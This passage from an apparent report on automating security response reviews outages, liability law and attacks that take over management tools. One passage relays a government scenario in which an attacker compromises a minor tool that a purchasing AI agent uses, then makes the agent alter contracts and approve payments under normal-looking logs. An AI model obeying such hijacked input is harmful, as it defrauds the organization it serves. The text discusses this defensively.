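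### A false signal: Microsoft Entra in April 2025

Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service for organizations, estimates the risk that an attacker has compromised each account. Customers decide in advance how Entra should respond at each risk level, so nobody approves individual responses. According to Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies*, a customer can have Entra demand a new password or block the user until someone deals with the risk.

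On Friday, April 18, 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been logging some users' full refresh tokens instead of only data about them. It corrected the logging and, as a sensible precaution, invalidated the tokens. That alone would only have made people sign in again, but the procedure also generated alerts that their credentials might have leaked, and customers' policies then locked the accounts.

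Microsoft told customers that the alerts occurred between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday, April 20. But *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), whose author was among those locked out, cites an audit log in which Entra revoked the author's tokens at 05:01 on Saturday. Microsoft may have given the wrong date.

Microsoft did not publish the number of accounts affected. The author's organization had one affected account. *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* (Apostol, 2025) cites forum posts from a provider that lost access to about a third of its accounts and another that received over 20,000 alerts.

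Acting only on the most serious alerts would not have helped, because the false alerts were rated high risk. Microsoft now explains that it gives leaked credentials this rating because it has matched the stolen password to the user's current one, so the leak is considered confirmed rather than probable. An administrator quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* saw users' risk go "from zero to high" with no other sign of trouble.

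Administrators could still restore access by marking users as safe or resetting their passwords, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025), which advises checking the time of each alert first. Clearing every alert at once could have let a real attacker back in. Microsoft's service health page showed no problem for the author's organization, so some administrators had to learn from one another that the alerts were false.

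### False detections: McAfee in 2010 and Microsoft Defender in 2023

At 6 a.m. Pacific time on April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a new file of virus definitions. One definition, for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a, also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate program that Windows needs to run. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software quarantined or deleted the program, and the computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. Within five hours of the release, McAfee had removed the file from its corporate download servers, according to a company statement carried by Krebs on Security (2010).

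McAfee's tests should have caught the error. According to a 404 Tech Support (2010) report on a talk by the company, they missed it because an engineer had altered the test environment to match a government customer's systems and nobody had restored it.

McAfee estimated that the error had affected 0.5% of its corporate customers, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. Those customers included police forces and hospitals, and the estimate doesn't show how many computers failed. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) mentions reports of networks with thousands of failed machines and of organizations that had to close until they fixed them.

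Bruneau also explains that recovery was slow because McAfee's central management tool, which had helped to spread the bad file, couldn't send the correction to computers that had lost their network connections. Someone had to start each computer in safe mode, copy a corrective file onto it and replace svchost.exe if it was missing. One administrator repaired some machines remotely with a startup script, but only where svchost.exe was still in place. ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* reports that McAfee also warned people not to restart an affected computer before repairing it, though many had probably tried that first.

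On January 13, 2023, a Microsoft Defender rule meant to stop Office macros from calling certain Windows functions began to match shortcut files after an update, and Defender deleted them from Start menus, taskbars and desktops. The programs were still installed, but people couldn't open them in the usual way. Microsoft's service notice, republished by AppRiver (2023), lists the start as 08:51 UTC and the release of a corrected update as 18:03, more than nine hours later. It contains no count of affected users or computers.

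The corrected update stopped the deletions but didn't restore the shortcuts. Because the computers still worked, customers could distribute a repair script over the network. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, describes a script that Microsoft had revised to version 5.0 by January 23. It could recreate shortcuts for many, but not all, of the affected programs.

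Defender deleted files only for customers who had set the rule to block mode. In audit mode, it just recorded the matches. But a company that ran the rule in audit mode for all of 2022, found no problems and switched to block mode on New Year's Day could still have lost files, because Microsoft changed the detection logic on January 13, after the trial had ended.

The rule's name, "Block Win32 API calls from Office macro", also gave customers no reason to expect it to delete shortcuts. In the terms of Zeltser's matrix, they had approved blocking but not deletion. Before letting software act alone, a company should find out everything the software can do to a computer, rather than rely on the name of a setting.

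### A crash without a response decision: CrowdStrike in July 2024

CrowdStrike's EDR product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensors small configuration files that describe new behavior to look for. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it released one for Windows to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Computers that received the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the outage affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Delta Air Lines later sued CrowdStrike over the outage.

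The file required the sensor to examine 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. When the sensor looked for the twenty-first, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why testing missed the mismatch. Every earlier test and release had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the twenty-first field, so the sensor had never needed to look at that input. The program that checked files before release was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21.

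CrowdStrike lists the success of four earlier releases of this kind among its reasons for trusting the new one. An agent's 60 correct isolations have the same weakness as evidence as those releases, because both records cover only the conditions that happened to arise.

The crash happened without Falcon detecting an attack or trying to contain anything, so computers with every automatic response switched off would presumably have crashed too. This matters to anyone granting response authority to such software, because limits on authority cover only its intended actions, not its malfunctions. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can block malware early but an error can crash the whole computer. A company could limit an EDR product to isolating five laptops an hour and still have a bad update crash all its Windows servers.

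Customers also had less control over updates than they may have realized. They could run an older version of the sensor, but that choice didn't apply to the configuration files. A vendor that can change detection rules this way can also change overnight which computers its software isolates.

Withdrawing the file stopped other computers from downloading it but did not fix those that already had it. Falcon's driver loads early in Windows startup, so an affected computer would restart, load the bad file and crash again, often before it could download the corrected version.

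Some computers downloaded the corrected file before crashing again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommends restarting on a wired network, because computers get online considerably faster that way than over Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand, following instructions such as Microsoft's *KB5042421*. Machines with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key, which would have been hard to get if the company kept its keys on a server that had crashed.

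CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on July 22. More than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by July 24, and about 99% by July 29, ten days after the withdrawal. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the crashed computers recovered. For example, if 30% of sensors had gone offline, 97% online would mean that a tenth of the crashed computers were still down.

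### An order from a person: Cloudflare in February 2025

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare runs R2, a service that stores customers' files. On February 6, 2025, an employee handling a routine complaint about a phishing site hosted on R2 disabled the R2 Gateway, which handles requests from every customer. The employee should have disabled only the storage or address named in the complaint. All R2 operations failed for 59 minutes. Cloudflare lost no stored files, though some log data never reached its destination. Cloudflare's report doesn't include the number of customers affected.

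The employee disabled the gateway at 08:12 UTC, and requests began to fail at 08:14. Alerts reached the R2 engineers within a few minutes, but they didn't find the cause until 08:42, when they reviewed recent changes to the service. At 08:46 they tried to switch the gateway back on and discovered that their administration tool depended on R2. They had to call in another team with deeper access and then redeploy the gateway. R2 recovered at 09:13.

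The engineers spent 28 minutes finding the cause and 31 minutes fixing it. They might have saved most of the 28 minutes if the abuse tool had automatically alerted them that someone had just disabled their service.

Cloudflare blames its tools as well as human error. The abuse system had no check to stop an employee from disabling a product in one of Cloudflare's own accounts. Cloudflare added a check and removed the option to disable products from the screen where staff review complaints. It also began work on requiring a second person's approval to disable a product in unusual cases.

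### Which safeguards would have helped

The table gives a judgment for each outage. "Approval" means that a person approves each response action or, for CrowdStrike, the update.

| Outage | Would approval have stopped it? | Would a staged rollout? | Would a limit on numbers? | Did the usual undo route work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra, 2025 | Perhaps, if approvers saw many alerts together | Probably, if Microsoft had invalidated a few tokens first | It would have reduced the lockouts | Yes |
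| McAfee, 2010 | Perhaps, if approvers recognized the program | Yes, with Windows XP SP3 in the test group | Only with a count shared by all computers | No, because computers lost their network |
| Defender, 2023 | Probably | Yes | It would have reduced the deletions | Partly, because some shortcuts were unrecoverable |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes, if it capped how many computers got the file at once | No, because computers crashed before updating |
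| Cloudflare, 2025 | A second approver might have | No, because it was a single action | No, because it was a single action | No, because the tool depended on R2 |

Human approval seems least useful when the approver would have seen the same misleading information as the software. An administrator asked to block one Entra user flagged as having a verified leaked password would probably have agreed. The alerts became suspicious only when several arrived at once for people with nothing in common. Even an expert might have approved McAfee's quarantine of svchost.exe, because real malware often hides inside it. A customer asked to approve CrowdStrike's file would have seen that it had passed validation and that earlier files had worked.

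At Cloudflare, a person had already made the decision. A second approver would have helped only if the request had made clear that the target was a production service. If the request had read "disable product, phishing complaint", the approver might well have agreed, as many reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did when they saw only a short description.

A staged rollout would probably have contained four of the five outages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the devices that eventually crashed, the file would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But a staged rollout works only if the first stage lasts long enough for someone to notice the problem. Even with computers failing worldwide, CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file, and a failure on 85,000 computers might have taken longer to notice. CrowdStrike has since added staged deployment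 for these files and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

Customers can also stage updates themselves. One reader who commented on Bruneau's article had test computers that received McAfee's files before the rest of the company. The test computers have to resemble the company's other machines, because a group made up entirely of newer Windows machines might have missed McAfee's error.

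Staging an update leaves computers in the later stages without the new protection while they wait. A delay of several hours would probably have done little harm in the case of CrowdStrike's file, which only gathered data. The same delay could do much more harm if the update stops ransomware that is already spreading among customers. A vendor could release such an update faster but should still try it on a small group first, even if only for half an hour.

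The effect of a limit on the number of actions depends on where the software counts them. Each McAfee installation needed to remove only one file to disable its computer, so a limit of ten files per computer would have changed nothing. A central limit on how many computers could remove the same file within an hour would have caught the error early, if each computer had to check with the central server before removing a Windows program. A numerical limit can't stop a single action like Cloudflare's, so only a rule about the action's target helps in that case.

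A company should separately test that the tool it would use to reverse an action doesn't depend on the system that the action disables. For example, an agent that isolates the only domain controller may lock out the people who could reconnect the controller. After two more outages in late 2025, Cloudflare revised its "break glass" procedures, which give staff emergency access when the normal route fails.

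### Why famous failures give no failure rate

These outages are well known because they were large and public. The phishing sites that Cloudflare took down correctly that week and the viruses that McAfee's software quarantined without incident went unreported. A list of outages can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it includes only some of the failures and none of the successful actions.

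The number of isolations matters most when a company compares software with people. Suppose its software automatically isolated 6,000 computers and caused three outages, while its analysts isolated 200 and caused one. The software caused more outages, but it did so in 0.05% of isolations, compared with 0.5% for the analysts. Even those rates could mislead if the analysts handled all the servers, where mistakes are more likely to cause an outage. A fair comparison would cover similar computers and similar alerts.

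The cost of each failure matters too. If an automatic isolation saves $300 on average when nothing goes badly wrong, a $30 million outage cancels the savings from 100,000 isolations. Delegation would lose money if such an outage happened once in 50,000 isolations, and would save far more than it lost if one happened once in 5 million. A company can't tell which rate is closer to the truth from five famous outages over 15 years, but it can learn from them how such failures happen and which safeguards might catch them.

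None of the five outages involved a language-model agent. When an agent's response causes downtime, the public is less likely to hear about it. McAfee, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare all had many customers who noticed the trouble at about the same time, so the companies could hardly avoid explaining it. An agent that works inside one company mostly disrupts that company, which may tell its customers only that it had a technical problem.

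A shortage of published cases would be weak evidence that security agents rarely cause outages. A company may not know that its agent caused one. If the agent and an ordinary playbook use the same service account, the log may record that the payroll account was disabled but not which of them disabled it. If the agent acts during a real attack, it can be hard to tell how much of the downtime it caused and how much the attacker caused. A company that does identify its agent as the cause has a security reason to keep the details private, because an attacker who knew what triggered the agent could trigger it again.

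A company can still measure its own rate if it records every response action, including the ones that went well, and who or what ordered each one.

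## Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike and liability for outages

A log of who ordered each response action can also become evidence, because a company that loses money in an outage may sue whoever caused it. The best-known example is Delta Air Lines' lawsuit over the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage. No response action caused that outage, but similar contract terms would probably decide who pays when an agent wrongly isolates a server.

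### What Delta says it lost

In a complaint filed in a Georgia state court in October 2024, Delta Air Lines (2024) estimates its out-of-pocket losses at more than $500 million, not counting future revenue or damage to its reputation. The airline canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Gizmodo cites $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, and says Delta saved $50 million on fuel. Fortune (2024) puts the lost revenue at $380 million, which would leave about $170 million of the $550 million as extra costs.

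Delta had not enabled automatic updates because it wanted to control changes to its systems. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached Delta's computers anyway because the setting did not apply to that type of file. Delta considers this a breach of contract because CrowdStrike had promised not to introduce any unauthorized "back door", or other routine designed to "disable, modify, damage or delete" Delta's data or equipment. Nobody suggests that CrowdStrike designed the file to crash computers, so Delta relies heavily on the argument that the update channel was a back door.

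In its complaint, Delta also accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence, computer trespass (interfering with computers without authority), trespass to property, fraud, selling a defective product and deceptive business practices. Delta says testing the file on one computer would have revealed the crash.

### CrowdStrike's answer

CrowdStrike relies first on its contract with Delta. Its lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the companies' June 2022 agreement caps the total either side can owe the other and excludes certain categories of loss, including "consequential" damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from a breach.

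Even if a court found that CrowdStrike had broken the contract and accepted Delta's figures, the exclusion could remove most of the $380 million in lost revenue, because courts often treat lost sales and profits as consequential damages. The cap would then reduce the rest to less than $10 million, or under 2% of the claimed loss. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive quoted by Security Management, says most security vendors' contracts have such terms, which can leave a customer with only "a nominal victory".

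Vendors have a reasonable argument for liability caps. Gizmodo cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, and a vendor that had to cover losses that large would need to charge much more. But with a cap in place, a customer should expect to bear nearly all of its own losses, however confident the vendor sounds about its product.

CrowdStrike also argues that Delta made its own losses worse. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the slow recovery on outdated systems and Delta's refusal of help. American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta took five, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. If a court agreed that Delta could have recovered as quickly as its competitors, CrowdStrike could argue that it owes nothing for the last two days.

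The comparison is suggestive, but the airlines may not have depended equally on the computers that crashed. Delta says it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Delta and CrowdStrike also disagree about CrowdStrike's offers of help. CrowdStrike says its chief executive contacted a Delta director within four hours, while Delta's side complains that an automated fix offered later introduced a second bug. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the US government has since closed its inquiry into Delta's handling of the disruption, but that inquiry doesn't settle what CrowdStrike owes.

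### Gross negligence and the 2025 ruling

Ordinary negligence is a lack of reasonable care. TechTarget describes gross negligence as reckless conduct by someone who knows it could cause severe damage and disregards that risk. Contracts often exempt gross negligence from liability caps, and some courts refuse to enforce a cap against it. A lawyer quoted by TechTarget thought Delta's contract "probably" contained such an exception. If so, Delta could recover hundreds of millions of dollars more if a court found the release reckless rather than careless.

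On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta proceed with its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Ellerbe noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". On trespass, Ellerbe accepted that Delta had adequately alleged knowing, unauthorized access, because the airline had opted out of automatic updates.

News reports disagreed about who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue "much of" its lawsuit, while Transportation Today reported that the judge had dismissed the bulk of it. Transportation Today's account overstates Delta's defeat, because Delta had already withdrawn its claims about a defective product and deceptive practices. Reports also differ on the fraud claim. CRN reports that the judge dismissed it, but the passage it quotes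 rejects only claims about statements made before the companies signed their agreement on June 30, 2022, so a narrower claim may have survived.

At this stage a Georgia court asks only whether Delta could win if its allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. CrowdStrike will presumably point out that it had tested earlier files of the same type and run a validation program on this one. Its decision to send the file to everyone at once will be harder to defend.

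Ellerbe was less receptive to Delta's attempt to avoid the economic loss rule, which generally prevents a company from using a negligence claim to recover losses that its contract already governs. The judge wrote that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have opted out of the rule. Transportation Today infers that the cap will probably apply, which may be right, but the passages it quotes are about the economic loss rule, and the judge doesn't appear to have ruled on the cap.

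The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, and no major ruling seems to have been reported since. No court has yet decided whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, whether the cap holds or whether Delta recovered too slowly. CrowdStrike defeated a lawsuit by its investors in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). But the investors had to show that executives meant to mislead them or were severely reckless about the truth of their statements, not that the company failed to test its file properly.

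### If an agent isolates the wrong server

Suppose an agent wrongly isolates an online shop's order server for 41 minutes and the shop misses $205,000 in orders. A vendor built the agent, a managed security provider runs it, and a manager at the shop approved its authority to act. The shop bears the loss unless it can make someone else pay, and its chances of doing so depend on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who might be responsible | Their likely answer |
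|---|---|---|
| The agent isolated a server although its settings allowed only laptops | The vendor | The contract caps damages and excludes lost sales |
| The provider's staff put the server in the laptop group by mistake | The provider | The shop never told them what the server did |
| The shop allowed the agent to isolate servers against the vendor's advice | The shop | None, because the shop has nobody else to sue |
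| The manager approved the grant after only six test cases | The shop, which may discipline the manager | The manager had authority to approve it and relied on the vendor's figures |

Several of these could be true at once, and a court might then divide the responsibility. If it assigned half to the vendor, the vendor would owe $102,500, but an exclusion of lost sales could reduce that to almost nothing. Legal fees could easily exceed the amount at stake. For an ordinary false containment, limiting the agent's targets and quickly releasing whatever it wrongly contains will therefore protect the shop much better than a right to sue.

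The shop's position on trespass would also differ from Delta's. If it had turned on automatic isolation for servers, it could hardly call the isolation unauthorized. It would have a better argument if it had excluded servers in writing. But Delta's claim depends on *knowing* access, and the vendor might not have known that its agent would isolate servers anyway. Courts do not seem to have ruled on whether an agent's choice can count as the vendor's knowing act, or on any wrongful isolation by an agent.

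### Liability for acting and for waiting

If ransomware is encrypting the order server and the agent waits for an approval that never comes, the shop could have a claim too, but it would be harder to prove. A wrongful isolation leaves a clear record of the command and the lost sales. For a delay, the shop would have to show that someone had a duty to act, that acting in time would have stopped the attack, and how much damage that would have prevented.

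Each company's duty depends largely on what it promised. A managed provider that agreed to contain ransomware within 15 minutes is in a weak position if it takes two hours. A vendor that sold a tool with automatic isolation switched off can reply that the customer chose to leave it off. As automatic containment becomes common, customers may argue that reasonable care requires it, at least for laptops at night. That argument would be much weaker for a database server, where even a careful company may prefer to wait for a person to decide.

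If a provider can be sued only for acting, it has a reason to wait too long. In the earlier database example, a wrong disconnection cost twice as much as delay, which put the threshold for acting alone at 67%. Suppose the provider runs the software and cares only about what it would have to pay itself:

| What the provider pays | Certainty at which it would let software act alone |
|---|---|
| All the harm from a wrong disconnection, nothing for delay | 100% |
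| Nothing for a wrong disconnection, all the harm from delay | 0% |
| Up to $50,000 for either | 50% |
| 10% of the harm from either | 67% |

If the provider pays the same percentage of both kinds of harm, it has the same threshold as the customer. A flat cap makes their thresholds differ because it reduces the larger cost more. Providers also care about their reputation and keeping customers, so they wouldn't follow these numbers exactly, but a contract that makes them pay for only one kind of mistake will encourage the other kind.

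### What a pre-authorization clause should settle

NIST advises companies to write into the contract whether an outside SOC may take a service offline. For an agent, a yes or no is too little. A useful clause on pre-approved actions would cover:

- **Targets and limits.** The agent may isolate up to five employee workstations an hour, for example, but no servers.
- **Evidence.** The contract names the detections that qualify, so that "high confidence" doesn't change whenever the vendor adjusts a score.
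- **Unanswered requests.** If the shop's on-call manager doesn't answer within ten minutes, the provider needs to know whether it can isolate a server that is encrypting files.
- **Permission or duty.** "May isolate" gives the provider a choice. "Must isolate within two minutes" makes delay a breach.
- **Release.** Someone at each company can order a release at any hour, within an agreed time.
- **Changes.** The vendor gives notice before it changes the model or widens what a setting allows.
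- **Losses.** The parties agree whether sales lost to a wrongful isolation count as direct damages, and whether breaking the agreed limits removes the cap.

Delta's contract prohibits unauthorized routines designed to disable Delta's equipment, but isolation software is meant to disable equipment. Under a clause like that, a dispute over a wrongful isolation would depend on whether the isolation was authorized, and a written list of permitted actions would settle much of the dispute.

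A provider will probably resist unlimited liability for lost sales. The shop could instead ask for a separate, higher cap for actions outside the agreed limits. This is easier to justify than a higher cap for every mistake, because a provider can prevent its software from isolating servers but can't guarantee that every permitted isolation is right.

### Business-interruption insurance

Business-interruption insurance covers income that a company loses while it can't operate normally. In July 2026, Homesite, one of United Airlines' insurers, asked a federal court to rule that it owed nothing under such a policy for the CrowdStrike outage (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). United has to cover the first $50 million of losses itself, an amount called the retention.

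Homesite alleges that United collected money from third parties for the outage and counted it toward the retention, when it should have subtracted the money from its claim. Suppose a company with a $50 million retention loses $60 million and recovers $8 million from a vendor. The insurers would pay $10 million under the method Homesite attributes to United, but $2 million under Homesite's method, which reduces the loss to $52 million. The parties also disagree about whether the policy covers goodwill payments to passengers and revenue from later flights that ran as scheduled.

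With a retention of that size, the insurer would pay none of the shop's $205,000 loss. Smaller companies have lower retentions, but many policies also exclude the first several hours of an interruption. Insurance is more useful against a rare disaster, such as an agent isolating every server in a data center and locking out the staff who could release them.

Even then, coverage may depend on how the policy classifies the cause. Cyber policies often distinguish a security failure, such as an intruder encrypting a server, from a system failure, such as a crash with no attacker. A policy may cover only the first, or set a lower limit for the second. If a security agent isolates a healthy server by mistake, the outage fits neither category well, because there was no intruder and the insurer could argue that the software did what the company configured it to do. The company would reply that disconnecting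 a healthy server is itself a failure.

Coverage is also uncertain when an agent makes a mistake during a real attack. If it isolates a healthy server along with one an intruder controls, the policy may cover both outages as part of the response to the attack, or only the outage of the compromised server. A company should ask its insurer about these cases in writing before it lets an agent isolate servers.

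### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in effect since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A vendor therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its agent made the decision. The same rule applies to the managed provider, and to the shop itself if a supplier cut off by the isolation sues it.

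*AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no examples of defendants who had succeeded with the defense. Air Canada tried a similar defense after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

Business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final law expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, as well as any other defense. The agent's vendor could still argue that the shop had mislabeled its server, and could probably rely on the cap in its contract.

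The law firm Baker Botts describes AB 316 as shifting accountability to those who build, modify or deploy AI. That slightly overstates the law's effect, because it creates no new right to sue and the shop would still have to prove every part of its case.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) protects some victims much more than AB 316 does, but it doesn't cover the shop's lost orders. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless.

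The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives a right to compensation only to people, not companies. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, and the loss of data that is not used for work. Under its recitals, "pure economic loss", which means lost money without any of these kinds of damage, does not trigger liability. A company therefore cannot recover lost revenue under the directive, although it can still sue under its contract or other national law.

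The French publication ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's terms, which make the client bear losses from its AI agent. The directive doesn't cover money that an agent loses, so it doesn't rule out such terms.

Suppose instead that an agent isolates a hospital's medication server and this injures a patient. The patient could claim against the agent's manufacturer, and no contract between the vendor and the hospital could limit that claim. The patient would have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but a court can presume the defect or the link if it is likely and technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. A managed provider that sells the agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. A provider that only supplies analysts probably doesn't, because the directive excludes services as such.

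The directive also covers some failures to act. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider its failure to do so when deciding whether it is defective. Suppose ransomware destroys a family's photos because their security software detected the attack but didn't stop it. That failure would count against the software, though it wouldn't prove a defect by itself. The manufacturer couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, because the directive doesn't allow reductions for the actions of third parties.

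Courts have not yet applied these rules to a security agent. They may have trouble deciding which products are new enough to be covered, such as a cloud agent first sold in 2025 whose model the vendor has since replaced several times. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over whether to revive such rules.

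### Answering for a grant inside the company

Legal liability determines who pays for an outage. It is separate from internal accountability, which covers who must explain a grant of authority, correct it and perhaps withdraw it. Zeltser's matrix names a person accountable for each grant, but that person doesn't normally have to pay the company's losses. A company would rarely sue a manager over an honest mistake, though it might dismiss one who ignored warnings.

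The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how the code asks providers of general-purpose AI models to assign four responsibilities for managing the largest risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company could divide responsibility for an isolation agent in the same way, with the incident-response lead owning the risk, SOC staff monitoring the agent, internal auditors checking its record, and a senior executive overseeing them all. The auditors shouldn't report to the lead, who has a reason to defend the original grant of authority.

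The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A lead who can't see the agent's log or lower its limits can do little to prevent the failures they would be blamed for.

Whoever approves the grant should record the evidence and any objections. In a later lawsuit, that record could show that the company took reasonable care, or that it knew the agent confused servers with laptops and approved it anyway.

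## Attacks that take over the tools used for response

An isolation agent's accuracy doesn't show what an intruder could do after taking control of it. An agent authorized to isolate 5,000 laptops holds credentials that an intruder could steal and use to disconnect all of them. The same risk applies to an EDR console, a SOAR platform, or the service an IT department uses to manage employees' computers. An attacker can also provoke a tool into harming its owner without taking control of it, and preventing this requires partly different safeguards.

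### Inherited authority

An intruder on one laptop normally has to find a way into the next, and each attempt gives the SOC another chance to notice. Taking over the tool that manages the laptops gives the intruder access to all of them, along with all the tool's permissions, including those its owner granted for emergencies and rarely uses.

The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done the work. If an attacker took over an isolation agent, the logs would also show the usual account sending the usual command. Malware scanners might find nothing either, because the attacker would be using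 the company's own management tool.

### Kaseya in July 2021

Kaseya sells software for managing computers remotely. Many of its customers are IT companies that look after other businesses' computers, so the software has authority over those computers too. In July 2021, the REvil ransomware gang exploited this authority, first compromising 60 of Kaseya's direct customers and then hitting around 1,500 businesses that depended on them, according to The Record.

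IT companies need the software to have permission to install and run programs for routine updates, and the gang used that permission to install ransomware. The businesses recovered separately, and there seems to be no reliable figure for their average recovery time.

A business that hires an outside SOC faces a similar risk. If the provider runs one isolation agent with one account for 25 customers, an attacker who steals that account can disconnect computers at all 25. Using a separate account for each customer would limit the damage from a stolen account to one customer, unless the provider stored all the credentials in the same place, where an attacker could steal them together.

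Attackers have repeatedly targeted this kind of software. The Record mentions a 2024 attack on ConnectWise's ScreenConnect that led to numerous ransomware attacks, and a later attack on N-able's N-central. In autumn 2026, another supply-chain attack hit ConnectWise, which Microsoft attributes to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that most of the group's attempts failed, but that in several cases it gained privileged access in under three hours.

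Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes abuse of application credentials, which programs use to sign in without a person. A security agent needs such credentials, and they require separate protection because a program can't answer a multifactor prompt on a phone.

### Stryker in March 2026

On March 11, 2026, the medical equipment maker Stryker disclosed in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that a cyberattack had disrupted its Microsoft systems worldwide. Its chief executive, Kevin Lobo, later put the number of wiped laptops at 40,000, according to the company's *Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

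The attackers abused the company's Microsoft Intune environment to wipe the devices, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Intune manages employees' computers and phones. Its wipe command, which counts as a delete under Zeltser's test, is useful when a laptop is lost or stolen.

A March 18 alert from CISA (2026), to which Microsoft and Stryker contributed, supports this account. Citing the attack on Stryker, CISA warns about the misuse of legitimate endpoint management software and recommends that a second administrator approve actions such as wiping devices. The alert does not describe how the attackers wiped Stryker's laptops, but its advice suggests that they used this kind of software.

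A pro-Iranian group called Handala claimed credit. On the day of the attack, neither Stryker nor any security agency had confirmed that an Iranian group was responsible, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026). MassDevice reports the attackers' claim that they erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. Lobo's 40,000 covers only laptops, so the two figures don't strictly conflict, but attackers have reason to exaggerate.

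Lobo said Stryker couldn't make products for almost three weeks. Its factories were fully operational again in the week of April 1. Until then, sales representatives took some orders by hand, and hospitals rescheduled some operations that needed personalized implants. An analyst cited by Healthcare Dive calculated that the quarter's sales were about $317 million below expectations. The permanent loss is probably much smaller, because Stryker expected to recover most of those sales later in the year.

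Stryker first said that it had found no malware. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected this on March 23 to say that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity, but that the file could not spread. Attackers who control a management service can wipe 40,000 laptops without the self-spreading malware that a wipe of that size would normally suggest.

The company also says its teams had to "regain access" to their environment, so the attackers had apparently locked out at least some of the people who needed to stop them. Several Stryker services for hospitals kept working because they ran on Amazon's and Google's cloud systems, separate from the corporate network. Nobody seems to have reported that an AI security agent played a part in this attack or the one through Kaseya, but an agent with permission to wipe laptops would give attackers one more account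 to steal.

### Responses that an attacker provokes

Suppose a company locks an account after ten failed sign-ins, to stop criminals from guessing passwords. Even when this rule works as designed, an attacker who knows only the employees' usernames can lock them all out by entering ten wrong passwords for each.

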